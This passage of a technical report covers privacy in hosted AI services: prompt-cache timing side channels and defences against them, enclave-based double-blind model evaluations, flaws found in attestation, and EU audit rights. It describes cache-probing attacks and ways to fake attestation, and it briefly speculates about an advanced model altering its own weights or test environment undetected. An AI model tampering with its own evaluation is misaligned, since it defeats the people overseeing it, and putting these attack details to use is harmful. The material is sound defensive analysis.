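| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | Anthropic |
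| Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through Google Cloud where Google manages the service | One organization | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure | One subscription | Pennas and colleagues |
| Google's Vertex AI | One project | Pennas and colleagues |
| vLLM, run by the operator itself | Everyone, unless the operator adds salts | Pennas and colleagues |

The same model can therefore have a different cache boundary depending on where a customer buys it. Suppose the contract-review vendor gives each of its 40 law firms a separate workspace at Anthropic. The firms' caches are separate while the vendor uses Anthropic's own API, but if it moves to Bedrock, the workspaces no longer keep them apart. Pennas and colleagues describe Bedrock's boundary as the account and Anthropic describes it as the organization, so a vendor that relies on separate Amazon accounts should ask Amazon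 which is right.

Within these boundaries, a prompt stays detectable as long as its cache entry lasts. On its newer models, OpenAI lets customers extend the usual 30-minute minimum to 12 hours. Anthropic offers cache lifetimes of five minutes or one hour. Neither company lets customers clear the cache by hand.

OpenAI also lets a customer divide its own organization's cache by attaching a `prompt_cache_key` to each request. It recommends a different key for each of an application's customers, and says that "separate keys help prevent cache-hit probing across users". Probing here means testing guessed prompts for cache hits. In their August 2026 study of relays, Sun and colleagues noted that OpenAI documented the key as a way to group requests, not as access control. The current advice goes further, but "help prevent" is still weaker than the flat statement that organizations do not share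 caches.

### Separation behind a relay

When a relay sends all its customers' requests through one provider account, account boundaries do not keep those customers apart, and buying more accounts helps only to a limited extent. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization, and OpenAI does not sell additional organizations through self-service. A relay with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces would have to put an average of ten customers in each cache. Some relays resell capacity from consumer subscriptions, which have no workspaces.

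Sun and colleagues propose that the relay calculate a separate label for each customer, much as KVGov calculates a salt. The relay feeds the customer's identity, the model, the provider and a version number into a keyed hash and attaches the result to the request. It must ignore any label the customer sends. The label must stay attached on every route the request might take, including retries, fallbacks to another provider and further relays, and the provider must apply it to both cache reads and cache writes. The relay should refuse any request for which it cannot guarantee this.

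They tested the label with NewAPI, one of the relay programs in their study, connected to OpenAI's real service. Without the label, one customer's request hit the other's cache entries in all three trials, and the same happened when the customers sent a forged label. With the relay's own label, there were no such hits in three trials, and each customer could still reuse its own entries. This is a very small test. The researchers also ran 50,000 simulated sequences of requests with failures deliberately added. None leaked, but the relay refused service in about a sixth of them. Real traffic would contain fewer failures, so the share of refusals should be smaller.

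Complete separation is expensive for a relay, because many customers use the same coding tools, whose public instructions can run to thousands of tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore share these instructions and add the customer's label just before the first private token. They estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from public chat logs behind the instructions of five such tools, with typical cache prices:

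| Arrangement | Modeled cost compared with one shared cache |
|---|---|
| Shared public instructions, separate private text | 1.7% to 2.5% higher |
| Complete separation | 2.29 to 3.14 times as high |

The shared part of the prompt has to end on a block boundary. If cached-token counts come in blocks of 128 and the public instructions end at token 3,000, the last full block ends at token 2,944. The relay should stop sharing there, because the next block would contain 56 public tokens and 72 private ones. The operator also has to check each public template and treat everything else, including dates, tool results and retrieved documents, as private.

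The small added cost is an estimate for a feature that relays could not buy when Sun and colleagues tested them. OpenAI's key applies to a whole request, so giving each customer its own key separates their caches completely, but at the higher cost. A relay could instead write the label into the prompt, after the public part. Two versions of this label lowered the score on a set of simple local tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, but there was no loss in a trial of 48 requests to a commercial model. The cheapest solution would be for providers to let relays specify where the private part of a prompt begins.

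### Designs that keep some sharing

Operators who run their own servers have more freedom, and several research groups have looked for a compromise between one shared cache and complete separation. How much time sharing saves depends on the traffic. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined three public collections of prompts in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* and found that reuse between different users ranged from 9% in long chats to 63% in a set of task prompts. With separate caches, the first token took 2% to 9% longer on a 13-billion-parameter model and 8% to 39% longer on a 70-billion-parameter model.

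**SafeKV** uses the content of each cache block to decide whether customers may share it. Every new block starts as private to the customer who sent it. A program checks the block for personal data in three stages while the model answers, so the check delays nobody. The first stage uses fixed patterns for things like email addresses and identity numbers, and the second uses a small language model. In the third, the large model itself reads the block together with the earlier conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests reach the third stage. If a block passes, every customer may reuse it, but a monitor makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious.

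For multi-turn chats on DeepSeek-R1, separate caches made the first token take 118% longer than one shared cache did, and SafeKV reduced this to 34%. SafeKV also processed up to 2.66 times as much text per second as separate caches. In more than 94% of the test periods, a simulated intruder could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text. SafeKV's weak point is its detector. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple requests but only about 50% on longer ones that needed context, where DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. A detector trained on names and account numbers might also clear confidential business text for sharing, such as a law firm's fee formula or an unusual indemnity clause, because it contains no personal data.

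**CacheSolidarity**, by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each entry, without reading the content, and flags the entry the first time another customer reuses it. After that, other customers can reuse text up to the flagged entry but cannot continue into entries that belong to someone else. Suppose three firms use the same template, followed by their own clients' names. The second firm reuses the template the first has cached, which sets the flag. The third firm can then reuse the template but not anything that follows it in another firm's prompt.

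CacheSolidarity's designers measured up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. They estimated that it protects 96.12% of prompts containing sensitive information, against 96.95% for SafeKV. SafeKV's code is not public, so they rebuilt it from its description for this comparison. CacheSolidarity does not protect a secret in the first block, or one that an intruder guesses correctly before any other customer has reused the entry, and its security proof excludes both cases. Pennas and colleagues write that "full cache isolation is the only reliable approach" where a customer needs absolute security.

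A variant of KVGov adds the salt where customers' prompts begin to differ instead of at the first block. Addagada argues that this reveals nothing, because everyone who uses the shared template gets the same hits on it. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, the estimated wait is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the time that full sharing would save. With a 1,500-token template, the variant would keep 63%. Addagada calculated these figures from measurements of ordinary caching and has not built the variant, which needs an option that vLLM lacks. The security results come from a simulation in which salted caches can never produce a hit between customers, and Addagada acknowledges that the 0% success rate for intruders follows from this setup.

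**CachePrune** also shares only text it classifies as harmless. In its strictest mode, it shares only fixed system instructions and documents that the application looks up to answer a question (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where the Savings Go*). Those documents depend on what the user asked, so a cache hit on one of them can reveal the subject of a private question.

### Why disguising the hit is not enough

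Another approach is to share the whole cache among customers but delay cache hits so that they take as long as misses. Gu and colleagues suggested this after their audit of commercial services, noting that the provider would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao, who also worked on the relay study, asked what happens to that saved time.

Common serving programs process requests in steps, each limited to a certain number of tokens, such as 2,048. They take waiting requests in order of arrival and do not pause while any are waiting. If a cache hit lets the server skip 1,024 tokens of one request, each request behind it moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. On an otherwise idle server running vLLM, a cache hit of this size made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

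A customer can therefore learn that a text was in the cache from the speed of its other requests, even if the service perfectly disguises the request that contained the text. Sun and Xiao measure how much the customer learns by its advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it was not. Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has 1. They replayed a public record of real traffic on their own server at up to half its capacity, and a single test had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The timing of the disguised request itself would have given an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity.

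Pennas and colleagues found that cache hits and misses become hard to tell apart when a server is busy, so their system, CacheSolidarity, can switch off its protection then. Sun and Xiao's results weaken the assumption that this is safe, because they suggest that other requests may still reveal a hit when its own timing no longer does.

Random delays also help less than expected. In Addagada's simulation, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds defeated one kind of timing test. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their measurements from an idle server, the advantage remained at about 0.99 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce it to 0.1, they needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the cached text, and users would notice most of these delays.

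The table shows what they concluded about the designs that share selectively:

| Design | What other customers can still detect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Use of any text that the detector cleared | Argument from the design |
| CachePrune | Use of shared documents | Argument from the design |
| KVGov, salted where prompts differ | Use of a shared template | Argument from the design |
| CacheSolidarity | The first reuse of an entry (advantage 0.98), and the flags themselves (0.97 to 0.98) | Tests on the designers' code |

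Sun and Xiao kept CacheSolidarity's protection on throughout their tests and fixed a bug in the public code that left old flags in place. The flags leak information because they change how much of a later request the server can reuse, which a customer can also notice.

The disagreement over the first three designs is partly about what should count as a leak. The designers accept that customers can detect text they consider harmless, while Sun and Xiao want to hide whether anyone has sent a given text. Addagada's argument holds for the instructions of a public coding tool, but not for a confidential template that two companies working on the same deal both use.

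Sun and Xiao tested only membership, meaning whether a complete text the tester already had was in the cache. From their false positive rate, they calculate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one in 100 candidates is in the cache, but at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is. They did not test any commercial service, and the advantage was often lower on larger GPUs, behind several servers and on nearly full machines.

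### The limit on hidden sharing

Sun and Xiao then proved that this problem does not depend on the design. If no customer can detect that others' text is in the cache, no customer benefits from it. A customer experiences the service only through what it can observe, such as the speed, content and price of its answers, so any improvement from sharing is also a sign of sharing.

The theorem also covers systems that leak a little. Let ε be the largest advantage that any customer can have in detecting whether one other account's text is in the cache. Suppose k other accounts have sent a certain text. Replace it in their requests with fresh random text, one account at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of anything our customer might observe by at most ε, so all of them together change it by at most kε. After the last one, nobody else's copy is left to reuse. The customer's average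 gain from the others' copies is therefore limited to

gain ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range of possible values, such as the longest possible wait. If answers never take more than 10 seconds, ε is 0.01 and five other accounts have sent the text, sharing it can shorten the average wait by at most half a second. If ε is 0, the gain is zero.

The limit is strict for text that few customers use but loosens as more customers use it. With 200 other accounts, the formula would allow a gain of 20 seconds, more than the longest wait, so the limit has no effect. The theorem therefore does not rule out sharing popular text with so little leakage, but it does not prove that a service could do so.

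The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The customer who benefits stays within ordinary rate limits. Whether a provider could pass savings only to much larger customers, and hide them from everyone else, remains open.
- The observer doesn't use the other customers' accounts, and the length and timing of those customers' requests do not depend on the content of the answers they receive. Otherwise their behavior could give the text away even with separate caches.
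- The time a step takes depends on how much text it processes and not on what the text says. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network. The tests still worked on one such model, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half of capacity.

A provider can in principle hide cache sharing completely by keeping its server on the schedule it would have had without any hits between customers, and leaving the processor idle during the skipped work. This saves the provider electricity but makes no customer's answer faster. The provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to wait a little extra at every step where a hit is possible. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server, within 0.4 to 50 seconds, these extra waits would add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token hit, and they would then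 keep growing.

They conclude that providers should use a separate salt for each trust domain, a group whose members do not need to hide their prompts from one another. Sharing between domains means accepting a leak, so a provider should make it an explicit option and state the risk. The relay arrangement is consistent with this recommendation because it shares only text that an operator has judged public.

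The provider usually cannot know the boundaries between domains. With the law firm, the vendor knows which requests come from which firm, but only the firm knows which of its lawyers it has barred from a particular case. The firm would have to tell the vendor about that boundary, and the vendor would have to include it with every request to the provider.

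## Evaluating a model inside confidential hardware

A salt stops customers from detecting one another's cached prompts, but the company that runs the server can still read all of them. Similarly, if an outside evaluator sends confidential test questions to a provider's ordinary service, the provider can read them, and they could end up in the training data of its next model. The provider could give the evaluator the model's weights instead, but few would risk sharing weights that can cost tens of millions of dollars to train. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

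One possible solution is to run the test in an enclave, so that neither side has to show the other anything except the result. Researchers have tried this in small pilots since 2024. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first such test of a company's proprietary model.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, encrypts its memory, so anyone who copies it, including the machine's operator, gets only encrypted data. The processor creates a new key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Intel and AMD build this feature into server processors as TDX and SEV-SNP, respectively, and Amazon's cloud has its own version, Nitro Enclaves.

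Large models also need GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one arrangement in which an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, then re-encrypts it for a GPU that has its own protected area. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with such an area.

A customer cannot tell from encryption alone whether the enclave is running the agreed program or one that copies everything to a third party. Attestation is meant to let the customer check. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, is hashed by the layer before it, which then hands over control. The processor signs these hashes with a private key derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

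*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google pilot, describes the other checks a careful user makes. The user sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The statement must also contain a public key that the enclave has just created, so that only this enclave can read what the user encrypts with it. The user then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if they all match.

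To know which hashes to expect, the user needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file. Otherwise the user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. The processor's firmware is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

### An evaluation step by step

Trask and colleagues' procedure resembles an earlier one by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. An evaluation goes roughly like this:

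1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree on the program that will run and the result it will release. Each can give the other a mock version of its model or questions to write code against.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. It can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties check the attestation.
4. The owner encrypts the weights for the enclave and sends them. The evaluator does the same with its questions and scoring code.
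5. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave puts the questions to the model.
6. The enclave sends the result to whichever party they chose and shuts down.

In Schnabl and colleagues' version, the enclave also signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, and posts it to a public log. A customer or regulator can look up the score without seeing the weights or the questions.

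The model's owner and the evaluator have a harder time agreeing on the code when it is a trade secret. The owner may not want to show how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how it scores answers. OpenMined's PySyft software lets each side black out parts of its program. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The list could include, for example, a function that adds two tables of numbers.

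### Whom the two sides have to trust

An enclave lets the owner and the evaluator rely less on each other, but they have to rely on several others:

| Party | What the owner and evaluator trust it to do |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | Keep its signing keys secret and write sound firmware |
| The company that operates the machines | Not attack the hardware physically or collude with the chip maker |
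| Whoever checks the attestation | Report any mismatch |
| Whoever reviews the code | Notice if the program would release too much |

Trask and colleagues argue that the machines' operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, which is reassuring only if they are separate companies. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon supplies both the security hardware and the cloud, and they acknowledge that everyone involved must trust Amazon.

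One proposal is to run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that an evaluator could believe the result if it trusted any one of those makers. But the model's weights and the audit questions would then be in several enclaves, and a breach of any one enclave could leak them.

### What the first prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, tested their design on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclaves had little memory and had to run the model on CPUs alone, so they quantized it, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This reduces 16 gigabytes of weights to roughly 4.

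They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XSum asks for summaries, and ToxicChat contains messages from real users, some of which try to get the model to misbehave. For comparison, they ran the quantized model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
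|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

The enclave itself made little difference to accuracy. With 500 questions, its 1.2-point gap from the ordinary processor is well within chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap from the GPU to quantization and a shorter context window. Some of the enclave's wrong answers were in the wrong format, and without these its score was 57.4%.

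The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The paper also reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. According to the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Quantization causes a further problem if the provider's customers use the full model. Schnabl and colleagues had an enclave quantize the model and sign the hashes of both versions. This proves that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the two produced almost the same number of toxic replies (12 and 13 out of 500) but differed by 7.5 points on exam questions. A good score for the quantized model is therefore only indirect evidence about the full one.

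### Confidential GPUs and larger models

Two points Schnabl and colleagues made about confidential GPUs are now out of date. They expected that a version using these GPUs might still cost about five times as much as ordinary computing, and wrote that several of them could not yet work together. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test in which Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight confidential H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the confidential hosting.

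The protection made GLM-5.1 about 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower with tools attached that copy out the model's internal activations. An evaluator might want such tools because some faults are hard to find from a model's answers alone.

Confidential computing adds more overhead when the tools are running, because the processor has to send the GPU more commands over an encrypted link. A server normally records the hundreds of GPU operations needed for one token, then replays the recording with a single command. The tools have to run their own code after each layer, so the processor must send the operations one by one.

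Much of the slowdown comes from the tools rather than the confidentiality protection. In one set of timings, attaching the tools to an unprotected server raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and adding the protection raised it to 2.168 seconds. The company expects to recover some of the lost time by running only the layers under study the slow way.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial across two organizations, which OpenMined carried out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In place of a secret model and secret test data, Anthropic's staff supplied GPT-2 and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

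A researcher first looked at mock versions of the model and data and wrote the test code. Both organizations reviewed the code and the rules for using their material, then approved the run. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

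The organizations could also see much of each other's setup, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Some participants wanted a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test used public assets, so it protected nothing confidential.

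The 2026 pilot involved real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two organizations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, on a single H100 in Google's cloud with an Intel TDX processor.

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, was one evaluator. It tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

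According to OpenMined, the two evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They report a slowdown of less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. The people who ran the pilot also wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment.

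Trask and colleagues mention three departures from their design. Google did not have time to rewrite the model's software to use only open-source components, so the evaluators could not inspect or check all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but its builds were not independently reproducible. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

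The evaluators had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model, ran the data center, supplied some code that nobody else could check, and vouched for the software in the enclave. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, so Google did not control everything. The pilot still made it much harder for Google to see the prompts than an ordinary test through its public service would have.

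Medical researchers use similar methods. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, the MedPerf platform now runs on Google's confidential computing service, where researchers can test medical models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

### Approved questions about private training data

Testing a model's answers is an indirect way to learn what it was trained on. An evaluator could instead ask questions about the training data itself. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried this with OpenMined on a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents that it hosted.

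The audit followed OpenMined's procedure for remote audits. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data, and EleutherAI approved it. EleutherAI then checked the results before releasing only a summary to the evaluator. The owner ran everything on its own computers, so this arrangement protected the data without an enclave.

The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about certain biological agents, and chose three fairly harmless ones as examples. The documents came mostly from the web, with an added set from the UK institute that was rich in the relevant material. The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, which gives a high score to a document that often uses a word few other documents contain:

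score = (how often the word occurs in the document) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. With 200,000 documents, each occurrence of a word that appears in only 50 of them counts for about 8.3, while each occurrence of a word that appears in half of them counts for 0.7.

The search flagged about 60 documents. The table gives the precision of these flags and the recall, which is the share of relevant documents that the search found:

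| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |

These results are good enough to answer yes or no, which was the purpose, but they can't support a claim that something is absent, since the search for RSV missed 40% of the relevant documents. The researchers could measure this only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An outside evaluator would not know this, so EleutherAI recommends measuring how well a search works before running it on data the evaluator cannot see.

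A law firm might want to know whether a provider's training data contains a particular client's name. But with approved queries, the provider reads the program and learns the name. The firm would also have to trust that the provider ran the search on the real training data. EleutherAI and OpenMined left proving this to later work.

### How the protection can fail

An attacker can also defeat an enclave without breaking its encryption. Meta commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit a WhatsApp feature that summarizes messages inside enclaves before the feature launched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Several would have let the attestation look valid while the protection failed.

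One fault was that the system loaded some settings after hashing its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load extra code that logged messages, and the hash would not have changed. The attestation also left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, which could have given a fake device access to protected memory.

WhatsApp's check of the signed statement had two other faults. The app accepted the firmware version that the enclave reported, which a compromised enclave could falsify, instead of using the reliable version number in AMD's signed certificate. The statement also contained no fresh random number from the user, so anyone who had once broken into an enclave could have reused its statement indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

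Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta built the service, not from the idea of enclaves, but it expects the same mistakes in other services. A valid attestation therefore assures an evaluator only about the things it covers.

Attestation also covers the software only at the moment it loads. In the mechanism Trask and colleagues describe, each layer hashes the next before starting it, which would not reveal a later change. They warn that if remote login were left on, an administrator could alter the code after the enclave had signed its statement. They also speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once, but hashing only at load time would not detect such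 a change.

Physical attacks are harder to fix with better software. Both Trask and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption protects the data even from someone with physical access to the machine. But Trail of Bits warns that the design of AMD's SEV-SNP does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and cites recently published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's enclaves. Meta had to add controls over which individual processors its service would trust.

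Schnabl and colleagues cite several earlier attacks on confidential hardware. One from 2025 used memory aliasing, in which two addresses that should be separate refer to the same place in memory. Others used malicious interrupts or patterns in the encrypted data. Manufacturers can fix some of these with new firmware, and users can then refuse any enclave that runs an older version. A leaked signing key would do more damage, because its holder could sign statements that certain software was running when it was not.

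Other customers of a cloud service would seldom be able to physically reach the hardware, but the company that runs the data center can. This matters most when that company is also a party to the evaluation, as Google was in 2026. Enclaves also protect data only during computation, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a carelessly stored backup of the weights could defeat that protection.

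### What the result gives away

An enclave releases whatever the approved program computes, even if the result reveals the data behind it. Suppose an auditor asks how many training documents mention an unannounced merger. If the answer is three, the auditor learns that the deal exists and that someone gave the provider documents about it.

Results that seem harmless separately can also reveal confidential data when combined. If one approved query gives a total for 40 law firms and another gives the total for 39 of them, the difference is the remaining firm's figure. Adding noise to the results, as in differential privacy, limits this. EleutherAI relied on its own staff to inspect each result before release. This protects the data if the reviewers are careful, but it also lets an owner withhold an embarrassing result.

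In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff read the model's complete answers, not only a score, while Google could not see the answers. If the model had memorized another person's text, that text could have appeared in an answer without Google noticing. AVERI's questions about weapons and crime were unlikely to bring out such text, but a memorization test in the same arrangement would need a rule on who may read the answers.

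A user might also reconstruct part of a model by questioning it, since encryption does not limit what the replies reveal. Schnabl and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### Whether customers use the model that was tested

A test result helps a customer only if the provider runs the same model for customers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a provider has a reason to use different versions, because the one that scores best on safety tests may not be the one that customers like most. The researchers want each version to have an identifier, which could be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about the model. But displaying a code would not by itself prove which version the provider is running.

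Schnabl and colleagues' design ties the identifier to the weights. When a customer opens a session, a new enclave downloads the signed audit results from the public log. The provider loads its model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the audit score, the prompt and the answer. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use this statement to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

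This would answer the law firm's question directly, but it would lose much of the savings from sharing a model. Each session starts in an enclave with empty memory, so customers cannot reuse one another's cached prompts. In the prototype, copying even the small quantized model into the enclave took up to two minutes. The customer must also check the statements or use software that does. A matching hash applies only to those exact weights, so any update to the model needs a new audit.

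Customers without attested access can test statistically whether the service has changed since the audit. They can send it the same prompts many times, both around the time of the audit and later, and check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. A clear difference shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have switched models, adjusted a setting or, as in the faults Anthropic described in 2025, introduced a bug that made the same model's answers worse. If the test finds no difference, the provider may still have made a change that affects only other kinds of prompt.

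In the 2026 pilot, Google loaded a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into an enclave, but the procedure did not compare it with the copies that serve customers. Those copies may also have filters and standing instructions that the tested copy lacked. A vendor's adapter would further change the model's behavior, even if the shared weights matched the audited hash.

### What the pilots leave unknown about other customers

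The 2026 pilot protected the owner's weights and the evaluator's tests. AVERI and the Singapore institute were testing how the model responds to harmful requests, so they did not examine whether one customer's data could reach another. A model that had memorized private contracts could still have done well on their tests.

An enclave started for a single evaluation also serves no other customers. It has no shared cache and no relay in front of it, and it does not choose among many firms' adapters. The faults that sent ChatGPT and Vertex AI users the wrong content arose in systems that many customers share, so a test in a private enclave would not have found them.

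EleutherAI's search was more relevant because it examined training data directly. But EleutherAI had assembled the dataset from public collections and the institute's documents, and it contained no customer files. An evaluator who ran the same search on a real provider's data might learn whether it contained certain material, but would still have to rely on the provider's assurance that the search covered all the data.

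## Audit rights, pooled audits and independent reports

An auditor who can enter a provider's offices, question its staff and read its records can check the provider's claims about its data. But those records contain other customers' material, which the provider has promised to keep confidential. EU financial law explicitly addresses this conflict. Most customers not covered by that law have only the audit rights they negotiate.

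### The right to inspect and its exception

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies. It governs their use of outside computing services, which would normally include a hosted model. The strictest terms apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its operations or its compliance with the law. An insurer would probably meet this test if it used a model to settle claims, but not if it only used the model to draft newsletters.

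For critical services, Article 30(3)(e) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the contract to grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the financial firm, any auditor it appoints and its regulator. The provider cannot use its other contracts to limit these rights.

The next item in the list is the right to agree on "alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". The article does not define these levels, but the insurer might, for example, accept an independent auditor's findings about the provider's logs instead of reading the logs itself. Because the parties must agree on the alternative, a provider apparently cannot refuse an audit just by citing its duty of confidentiality to other clients.

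In August 2023 someone asked the EU's financial authorities whether a contract needs this second clause if the provider has already accepted unrestricted access. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, lists the question as *2751* with the status "Rejected", so the entry does not settle the point.

DORA requires financial firms to obtain these terms from their providers. It gives no audit right to a law firm that uses the same model. The smallest financial firms, which the act calls microenterprises, may agree to leave audits to an independent party that the provider appoints, and can ask that party for information at any time.

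A firm may also have no contract with the company that can answer its question. If the insurer buys claims software from a vendor and another company runs the model, the insurer's contract is with the vendor. DORA requires the insurer to assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would limit its ability to monitor the service.

### Pooled audits

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervision, published guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. As Rummel (2019), in *Guidelines on outsourcing*, explains, they offer banks and payment companies two alternatives to inspecting a provider alone:

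- In a pooled audit, several customers of the same provider organize one inspection and carry it out together or appoint someone to do it.
- The provider can supply certifications and audit reports. A bank should not rely on these alone over time.

Auditors must also avoid material risks to other customers, including risks to their confidentiality.

These alternatives were partly a concession to the providers' bargaining power. A source quoted by Computer Weekly said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept unlimited access to their data centers, but that the large cloud companies had accepted the indirect methods.

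A pooled audit suits a shared model because one team reads the sensitive records once, and ten banks together can afford a specialist that one bank could not. But the common scope may leave out something that matters to only one member, such as how the provider stores that bank's private adapter.

Later official answers limit how much a firm can delegate. EIOPA's *DORA 252* answers a July 2025 question about whether a regular joint audit could replace separate audits at a provider owned by the financial firms that use it. It confirms that firms may pool their audits, but each firm's management remains responsible for approving the auditor, scope, method and frequency. Each firm must also keep the right to run its own audit.

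According to *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, a contract may cap the number of audits only if the firm agrees and can still carry out an extra audit when it finds one necessary. A bank that suspects a leak therefore does not have to wait for the next scheduled audit.

The EBA published new guidelines on September 18, 2026, but they cover only services other than computing. The EBA had not yet set a date for them to take effect. Once they do, they will replace the 2019 guidelines and leave computing services to DORA, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). A bank negotiating an audit of a hosted model should therefore start from DORA.

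### Inspections by public authorities

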